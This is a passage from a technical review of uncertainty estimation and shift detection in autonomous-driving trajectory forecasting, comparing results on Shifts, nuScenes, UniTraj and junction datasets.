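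Wiederer and colleagues report improvements of 2.8% in shift detection and 10.1% in uncertainty estimation. The first is a gain of 2.8 percentage points in ROC-AUC, from 54.0% for Pustynnikov and Eremeev's entry to 56.8%. Part of it may come from the new forecaster, HiVT, because one of the older scores reached 54.6% when applied to it. The second is a relative reduction in R-AUC, from the baseline's 0.258 m to 0.232 m. The two methods have almost the same mean weighted ADE, so this reduction comes mainly from better ranking of forecasts by uncertainty. The new method also uses one forecaster instead of the baseline's five.

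The most informative comparison applies several scores to the same HiVT forecasts. Random ranking has an R-AUC of 0.536 m and perfect ranking 0.190 m. Ranking by predicted error gives 0.232 m, a normalised score of 0.88. Ranking by the forecaster's own predicted spread gives 0.244 m (0.84), and SNGP gives 0.265 m (0.78). The Gaussian mixture gives only 0.440 m (0.28), although it is the best shift detector of the group. Separating parked cars from moving ones might by itself give about 0.74, on the same assumptions as before, so the predicted error may rank forecasts for moving traffic less well than 0.88 suggests.

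The predicted error ranks forecasts almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow. Compared with random ranking, it reduces R-AUC by 56% in the new cities and 57% in Moscow. This is encouraging because the network learned only from errors in Moscow. The mixture reduces R-AUC by 15% in Moscow and 25% in the new cities, so unfamiliar features are a better sign of error when the data has actually shifted, though still a much weaker one than the predicted error.

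The mixture might still catch some of what Guo and Su call silent failures, in which accuracy collapses but forecasts remain plausible and reported uncertainty does not rise. Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use the two scores. A first test would combine them, with weights chosen on the development cities, and check whether R-AUC in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor falls below the 0.272 m obtained with the predicted error alone.

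The fixed-spread version of HiVT has an R-AUC of 2.21 on the competition's own measure, 14% lower than the winner's. Its mean cNLL is 24% lower than the winner's, so this record too comes from better forecasts rather than better ranking.

### Why a perfect shift detector would find few bad forecasts

The published averages make it possible to calculate how much shift detection could help on Shifts. In HiVT's results, about a fifth of the forecasts come from the new cities. Their mean weighted ADE is 1.23 m, compared with 1.03 m in Moscow. Suppose a score identified every forecast from the new cities but ranked forecasts at random within each place. Its ROC-AUC for shift detection would be 100%. The retention curve would fall from 1.07 m to 0.82 m as the new cities' forecasts were replaced, then in a straight line to zero:

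R-AUC = 0.2 × (1.07 + 0.82)/2 + 0.8 × 0.82/2 ≈ 0.52 m

That is only 3% better than random ranking, while ranking by predicted error is 57% better. Most poor forecasts come from Moscow because most forecasts do, and forecasts from elsewhere are only 20% worse on average.

Conversely, even a score equal to the true error would detect the shift poorly, as with the baselines. For HiVT, such a score would have a ROC-AUC of about 54% if the errors are again exponential. The predicted error's ROC-AUC of 52.3% is low but close to this value, and the Gaussian mixture's is above 54%. A detector with a much higher ROC-AUC must be responding to differences between the places that have little effect on HiVT's errors, such as the look of the lane map or the noise in the tracks.

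### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues raised ROC-AUC on Shifts from 56.8% to 71.0% with their gradient score, which they compute by predicting the second half of the observed track from the first. They interpolate the first 12 of the 25 observed positions to make 25, then pass these to the unchanged encoder of Wiederer and colleagues' forecaster. A new decoder predicts the other 13 positions as a mixture of Gaussians. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the 13 observed positions, and the score is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs to the decoder's last layer.

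The result depends heavily on where the gradient is measured. Measuring it at the encoder's features instead of the last layer gives 60.2%, and measuring it over all the network's parameters gives 58.7%. Using the loss itself as the score gives only 51.0%, little better than guessing. Networks that reconstruct the whole observed track, or randomly hidden parts of it, reach at most 57.5% with any of these scores.

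De Vita and colleagues argue that gradients contain more information than the loss. The formula for a Gaussian suggests a more specific explanation. For one coordinate with prediction error e and predicted spread σ, the gradient with respect to the mean has size e/σ². If the forecast for a moving car has an error and a spread of 1 m, the gradient is 1. If a parked car's position jitters by 5 cm and the predicted spread is also 5 cm, the gradient is 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20, although the loss is lower. The score could therefore be very sensitive to small irregularities in tracks that should be easy to predict.

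If this happens on Shifts, the detector may partly be responding to different tracking noise in the new cities or in bad weather. That would explain why it separates the places much better than forecast errors do. It would also make the detector a poor guide for a planner, because it would flag parked cars whose forecasts are nearly perfect. Computing ROC-AUC separately for parked and moving vehicles would test this explanation.

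A fixed threshold would at least flag more forecasts in the new cities than in Moscow. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both places, a threshold that flags 5% of forecasts in Moscow would flag about 19% in the new cities, compared with 8% for the Gaussian mixture. It is unknown whether those 19% include the worst forecasts, because De Vita and colleagues did not compare their score with forecast error on Shifts.

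The paper's closest evidence on failures comes from a driving simulator, where the score was used to monitor a driving policy. One second before impact, the score separated episodes that ended in a collision from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 96.1% at intersections, against 67.9% for the best alternative. The score can therefore give useful warnings of danger, but a collision caused by a driving policy is not the same as a poor forecast of another vehicle. The decoder had also trained only on safe episodes, so unusual motion and danger were closely linked in this test.

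The detector is less reliable on Argoverse 1, where unfamiliar manoeuvres often gave smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. Results on Argoverse 1 also varied more between training runs.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) criticise the widespread practice of testing each method on its own kind of shift, which leaves no common basis for comparison. Their benchmark splits WOMD in three standard ways, but it measures displacement, misses and collisions, not uncertainty scores. The gradient score would be easy to compare directly on Shifts, because it uses the same encoder as Wiederer and colleagues' forecaster. Ranking that forecaster's errors by gradient would give an R-AUC to compare with the 0.232 m obtained by ranking them by predicted error.

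## Whether uncertainty follows error on other datasets and in other cities

On Shifts, the baselines' uncertainty scores ranked errors almost as well in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Moscow, but the scores were hardly higher in the new cities, even though the errors were. One dataset can't show whether this is typical. Other evidence is scattered, because most studies that test forecasters in a new location measure only accuracy, and most studies of uncertainty use only one dataset. A study is useful here only if it reports what changed between training and testing, which uncertainty score the forecaster produced, whether the error rose, and whether the score rose with it.

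### Damaged inputs raise the scores but weaken the ranking

The most detailed figures come from artificial shifts. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, another version of *Stochasticity in Motion*, damaged the scenes of nuScenes in four ways:

- They reversed the target vehicle's history.
- They shuffled that history at random.
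- They set half of the history to zero for the target and all surrounding vehicles.
- They deleted a random three quarters of the lanes.

Two more versions of the data combined several of these changes. The forecasts came from an ensemble of three designs (LAformer, PGP and LaPred). The error rose in every damaged version. The table gives the Pearson correlation between minADE₅ and each kind of uncertainty.

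| Scenes | Total entropy | Mean entropy (data uncertainty) | Mutual information (model uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Lanes deleted | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| History reversed | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| History shuffled | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| History shuffled, lanes deleted | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Half the history zero | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Half zero, shuffled, lanes deleted | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

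Averaged over the six damaged versions, the correlation for total entropy falls from 0.38 to about 0.32, while the correlation for mutual information stays at about 0.29. Model uncertainty therefore becomes relatively more useful when the inputs are unfamiliar. That makes sense, because a larger share of the error then comes from what the models don't know rather than from what drivers might choose to do. An ensemble of three PGP models shows the same pattern.

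Even the best of these correlations is modest. Suppose scores and errors were normally distributed, and a vehicle flagged the tenth of its forecasts with the highest uncertainty scores. At a correlation of 0.38, it would flag about 26% of the worst tenth of forecasts, and at 0.24, about 19%. Flagging at random would catch 10%. Real errors are more skewed, so these percentages are rough.

The damage changed the level of the scores more than their ranking. In almost every damaged version, the median mutual information exceeded the upper quartile of the original scenes, so a threshold that flags a quarter of the original scenes would flag more than half of the damaged ones. Data uncertainty also rose, though less clearly. That rise isn't necessarily a fault, because deleting lanes removes information and leaves more futures possible.

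The exception was the version with half the history set to zero, where the median mutual information rose but stayed below that quartile. The correlation between mutual information and error also fell sharply, possibly because zero is the vehicle's current position in coordinates centred on the vehicle. A history of zeros may look like that of a stationary car, which is common in the training data.

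This exception probably resembles a new city more than the shuffled histories do. A real car never jumps back and forth between positions, so a shuffled history is clearly broken. A car in Singapore drives smoothly along a lane, so its track would not be unusual for a forecaster trained in Boston. The strong response to shuffled histories is therefore weak evidence that mutual information would rise in a new city.

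Distelzweig and colleagues also compared their scores with the variance of log-likelihoods from Robust Imitative Planning. On the original scenes, this variance had a correlation with minADE₅ of 0.06 for the mixed ensemble and at most 0.17 for any other ensemble. Their version of the method computes the variance for the true future trajectory, which a vehicle doesn't know while driving, so the vehicle couldn't use the variance as a warning.

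The advantage of ensembles over single models is less certain. With five candidate trajectories, a single LAformer had a correlation of 0.26 and an ensemble of three had 0.39. But the single model output its most probable trajectories, whereas an optimisation step chose the ensemble's candidates to keep the expected minADE low. With ten candidates, the single LAformer also reached 0.39. The other ensembles still had higher correlations than the single models with ten candidates, at 0.33 against 0.29 for PGP and 0.25 against 0.12 for LaPred.

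### Worse probabilities between Boston and Singapore

Manas and colleagues tested a real change of city, between Boston and Singapore. Their forecaster, SHIFT, assigns probabilities to 415 fixed trajectories, and its final error rises when it moves between the two cities. They also measured how good the probabilities are in each city, using negative log-likelihood (NLL) and rank. The NLL is −ln p, where p is the probability of the fixed trajectory that best matches the true one. The rank is that trajectory's position when all 415 are sorted by probability, so 1 is best.

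The baselines are two versions of SNGP, which estimates uncertainty from a scene's distance to the training data. One of them also learns traffic rules, as SHIFT does.

| | Tested in Boston, trained there | Tested in Boston, trained in Singapore | Tested in Singapore, trained there | Tested in Singapore, trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL: SNGP without rules | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.52 |
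| NLL: SNGP with rules | 3.22 | 3.60 | 3.29 | 3.46 |
| NLL: SHIFT | 3.19 | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.47 |
| Rank: SNGP without rules | 13.6 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| Rank: SNGP with rules | 12.6 | 19.3 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Rank: SHIFT | 12.2 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 16.6 |

An NLL of 3.19 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.1% for the right trajectory, and an NLL of 3.54 to 2.9%. Assigning equal probabilities to all 415 trajectories would give an NLL of 6.03, so even the transferred models do much better than chance.

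SHIFT has the best value in nearly every column, but its NLL is no more stable than the baselines' when the city changes. It rises by 0.35 in Boston and 0.24 in Singapore, compared with 0.38 and 0.17 for SNGP with rules. SHIFT's rank worsens less, by 5.3 and 4.2 places, compared with 6.8 and 5.0 for SNGP with rules. The version without rules is hard to judge because its two home results are identical, including their standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

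Manas and colleagues also trained SHIFT on a tenth of the nuScenes training data from both cities, about 3,200 samples. This model had an NLL of 3.45 and a rank of 17.2 on the ordinary test set. Training in one city and testing in the other therefore harmed the probabilities about as much as discarding nine tenths of the training data, although the test sets differ.

None of this shows whether SHIFT became less confident in the new city. The paper reports calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, only for models trained and tested on both cities together. The error was 0.02 for SHIFT, 0.03 for both versions of SNGP and 0.05 for CoverNet, the design they all build on. The models may be less well calibrated in a city they were not trained on.

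Manas and colleagues treat NLL and rank as signs of calibration, but both also get worse when a forecaster's predictions are less informative. Comparing the average NLL with the average entropy of the same probabilities would separate the two effects, because the two averages are equal if the probabilities are right. In Boston, the Boston-trained model's NLL is 3.19 and the Singapore-trained model's is 3.54. Suppose the Boston-trained model's average entropy there is also 3.19. If the Singapore-trained model's entropy is 3.54, its confidence has fallen as far as it should, but if its entropy is still 3.19, it is overconfident by 0.35 nats. This check needs only the forecasts the team already has.

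SHIFT also estimates model uncertainty separately from data uncertainty, but the results by city don't include those estimates, which would most directly show whether uncertainty follows error in other cities.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) more directly compares the entropy of forecasts in familiar and unfamiliar places. It uses the INTERACTION dataset, which has recordings from 18 locations. About 35% of the test data have maps and traffic conditions absent from training. This comparison can show whether entropy is higher in unfamiliar places, but not whether forecasts with higher entropy have larger errors.

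### The probability penalty between datasets

Feng and colleagues did not test an uncertainty score in UniTraj, but the average probability penalty, (1 − p)², gives an indirect signal. They do not publish this penalty, so the values below are calculated by subtracting their rounded minFDE from their rounded brier-minFDE. Each cell gives the native model's penalty first, then the transferred model's. The rows run from the smallest increase in minFDE to the largest, and this order is the same for both forecasters.

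| Source → target | Increase in MTR's minFDE | MTR's penalty | Wayformer's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOMD → nuScenes | 0.19 m | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | 0.77 m | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| WOMD → Argoverse 2 | 1.46 m | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | 2.21 m | 0.40 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.75 |
| Argoverse 2 → WOMD | 2.26 m | 0.35 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
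| nuScenes → WOMD | 4.94 m | 0.35 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.68 |

Giving each of the six candidates a probability of one sixth would produce a penalty of (5/6)² = 0.69. On WOMD, the native MTR's penalty is far lower than this, but the transferred versions' penalties are barely lower. MTR's penalty also rises most where its distance error rises most.

Wayformer shows no such pattern. Its penalty on WOMD barely changes, although its minFDE there rises by up to 5 m, and the penalty appears to fall in the transfer from WOMD to Argoverse 2. AutoBot's vehicle results are inconclusive because one of its penalties is above the possible maximum of 1.

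AutoBot's pedestrian forecasts, which Feng and colleagues report separately, do not follow MTR's pattern either. On Argoverse 2, the WOMD-trained model's minFDE is only 9% higher than that of the model trained on Argoverse 2, but the penalty rises from 0.57 to 0.71. On WOMD, the Argoverse 2-trained model's minFDE is 37% higher than that of the model trained on WOMD, while the penalty rises only from 0.64 to 0.65.

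The penalty would be a weak test of uncertainty even if the pattern were consistent. It depends only on the probability given to the closest candidate, so it can't distinguish doubt from misplaced confidence. The penalty is 0.69 if all six candidates have a probability of one sixth, and also if the closest has one sixth and a single wrong candidate has the other five sixths. A planner would have good reason to brake early in the first case but little in the second.

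The penalty can also rise without any change in the forecaster's confidence. When all six candidates end far from the truth, which one is closest may have little to do with their probabilities. If there is no relation, the expected penalty is between 0.69, for equal probabilities, and 0.83, for a forecaster that assigns all the probability to one candidate. MTR could therefore report the same probabilities on familiar and unfamiliar data, and its penalty would still rise towards 0.69 or higher as its candidates got worse. The penalty is also an average over the whole test set, so it gives no information on ranking.

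Feng and colleagues could get a much better test from the same forecasts by comparing the entropy of each vehicle's six probabilities with that vehicle's minFDE.

### Uncertainty scores tested on other real datasets

Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, compared two forecasters across Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts. They also introduced an uncertainty estimate and showed how it could improve accuracy across datasets. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, this estimate is the variance of a heat map that gives a probability for every place the vehicle might be in the future.

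The variance of a heat map, unlike the entropy of candidate probabilities, depends on how far apart the possible positions are. If a car is equally likely to end 10 m to the left or 10 m to the right, the sideways variance is 100 m². If all the probability lies within about a metre of one point, the variance is about 1 m². But variance is also high at a junction where the driver could turn either way, so a high value alone does not show that a place is unfamiliar.

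Better accuracy across datasets also does not show that an uncertainty score rises with error. To choose between two forecasts for the same vehicle, a score only has to be lower for the better one, and it could still be far too low for both in a new city. Feng and colleagues add that the 2022 study gives limited insight into why accuracy falls between datasets and is hard to extend because its code is not public.

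Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, used recordings of six junctions: one in Tianjin, one in Bulgaria and four in the United States. They trained forecasters on each junction and tested them on all six, which gives 30 transfers. The forecaster, GRIP++, outputs a single trajectory for the next 3 s, so the uncertainty has to come from the disagreement among five copies. At each future time step, the score is

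H = 1 + ln(2π) + ln(σₓσᵧ)

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the five predicted positions along the two axes. The overall score is the average of H over all time steps. If the five positions have a spread of 0.5 m in each direction, H is 1.45 nats. If the spread is 2 m, H is 4.22 nats.

Shao and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles make forecasts more robust and estimate model uncertainty better than dropout does. When they trained and tested on the same junction, the ensemble's average error was 4% to 9% lower than a single model's. Dropout raised the error at five of the six junctions, by up to 35%. But they switched off half of the network's units at a time, and switching off fewer might have raised the error less.

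In their setting, it is difficult to tell whether a higher score is a response to an unfamiliar place, because the junctions differ greatly in difficulty. An ensemble trained on the same junction where it is tested has a final error of 0.83 m in Tianjin and 1.88 m at one of the American junctions. Errors could therefore more than double between the two for reasons unrelated to transfer.

Speed also complicates the comparison because it can raise both the score and the error. Shao and colleagues found that the target's motion has a relatively strong effect on both. Suppose the five models always disagree by 5% about how far a car will travel. After 3 s, the spread is 0.75 m for a car at 5 m/s and 2.25 m for one at 15 m/s, so H is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats higher for the faster car. Faster cars also tend to have larger errors, so the score would track the error fairly well even if unfamiliar situations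 did not raise it. Comparing only vehicles of similar speed would remove this effect and would be a useful check for any score measured in metres.

### Evidential forecasters

An evidential forecaster is designed to estimate model uncertainty in a single run by predicting how much evidence supports its forecast. For a choice among manoeuvres, it can output something like counts instead of probabilities. Counts of 60, 30 and 10 for "straight", "left" and "right" give the same probabilities as counts of 6, 3 and 1, but indicate ten times as much evidence. The total count should fall in a new city.

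Manas and colleagues credit Itkina and Kochenderfer's *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* with showing that it is important to estimate model uncertainty in this way. The forecaster in that paper, like SHIFT, treats prediction as a choice among classes. Marvi and colleagues' newer evidential forecaster predicts positions directly, but they did not test it on an unfamiliar dataset.

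Shao and colleagues point out that evidential methods ignore uncertainty about the network's weights, so some researchers don't count what these methods measure as model uncertainty. This also matters in practice, because a method that uses a single network can't detect mistakes by comparing its forecasts with those of other networks.

### Where the tests agree

The table compares four tests, including two from earlier sections: the Shifts baseline and the study in which Shao's group predicted manoeuvres at junctions.

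| Test | What changed | Error | Level of the score | Link between score and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues, mutual information | Damaged nuScenes inputs | Rose | Rose, usually clearly | Correlation about unchanged on average, but 0.16 to 0.41 depending on the damage |
| Manoeuvres at junctions, mutual information | China to Bulgaria and the United States | Rose | Rose from 0.068 to 0.100 and 0.148 | Weaker than for total entropy at all three junctions |
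| Shifts baseline, averaged log-likelihood | Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Rose | Hardly changed | Almost as strong as in Moscow |
| Manas and colleagues, class probabilities | Boston to Singapore and back | Rose | Not published | Not published |

The error rose in all four tests, and disagreement among models also rose in the two tests that measured it separately. On familiar data, total entropy was generally a better guide to individual errors than disagreement was in both of those tests. However, mutual information was slightly better for the two ensembles in Distelzweig and colleagues' study that used only LaPred, one built from separate models and one with dropout. Similarly, in Wiederer and colleagues' results on Shifts, the score that was best at detecting a shift was poor at ranking errors. A vehicle probably needs one score for detecting shifts and another for ranking errors.

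The Shifts baseline seems to be the exception, but its score mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Its shift is also subtler, because the same company recorded the data in Moscow and Ann Arbor, with intact tracks and maps, whereas the junctions differ in country and partly in recording method, and the damaged scenes contain motion that no car could perform. It is still unclear whether models would disagree more in a new city if everything else stayed the same.

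Deep ensembles outperformed dropout on familiar data in two studies, one by Shao and colleagues and the other by Distelzweig and colleagues. In a wider comparison that included the damaged scenes, however, two of the three designs improved on the single model more often with dropout than with a deep ensemble. The mixed ensemble did best, which supports combining different designs instead of training copies of one.

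Very few of these studies test a forecaster on a different real dataset from the one it was trained on. Of those that do, only Gilles and colleagues and the two studies by Shao's group also score its uncertainty. Shao's group used recordings from drones and fixed cameras, which look down on a junction and lose sight of fewer vehicles than a car's sensors do. The 2022 workshop paper by Gilles and colleagues is therefore the only evidence on uncertainty under such a transfer for forecasters that rely on car-mounted sensors. Newer work has not filled this gap. The *ControlledShifts* benchmark of 2026 standardises the shifts but doesn't score uncertainty.
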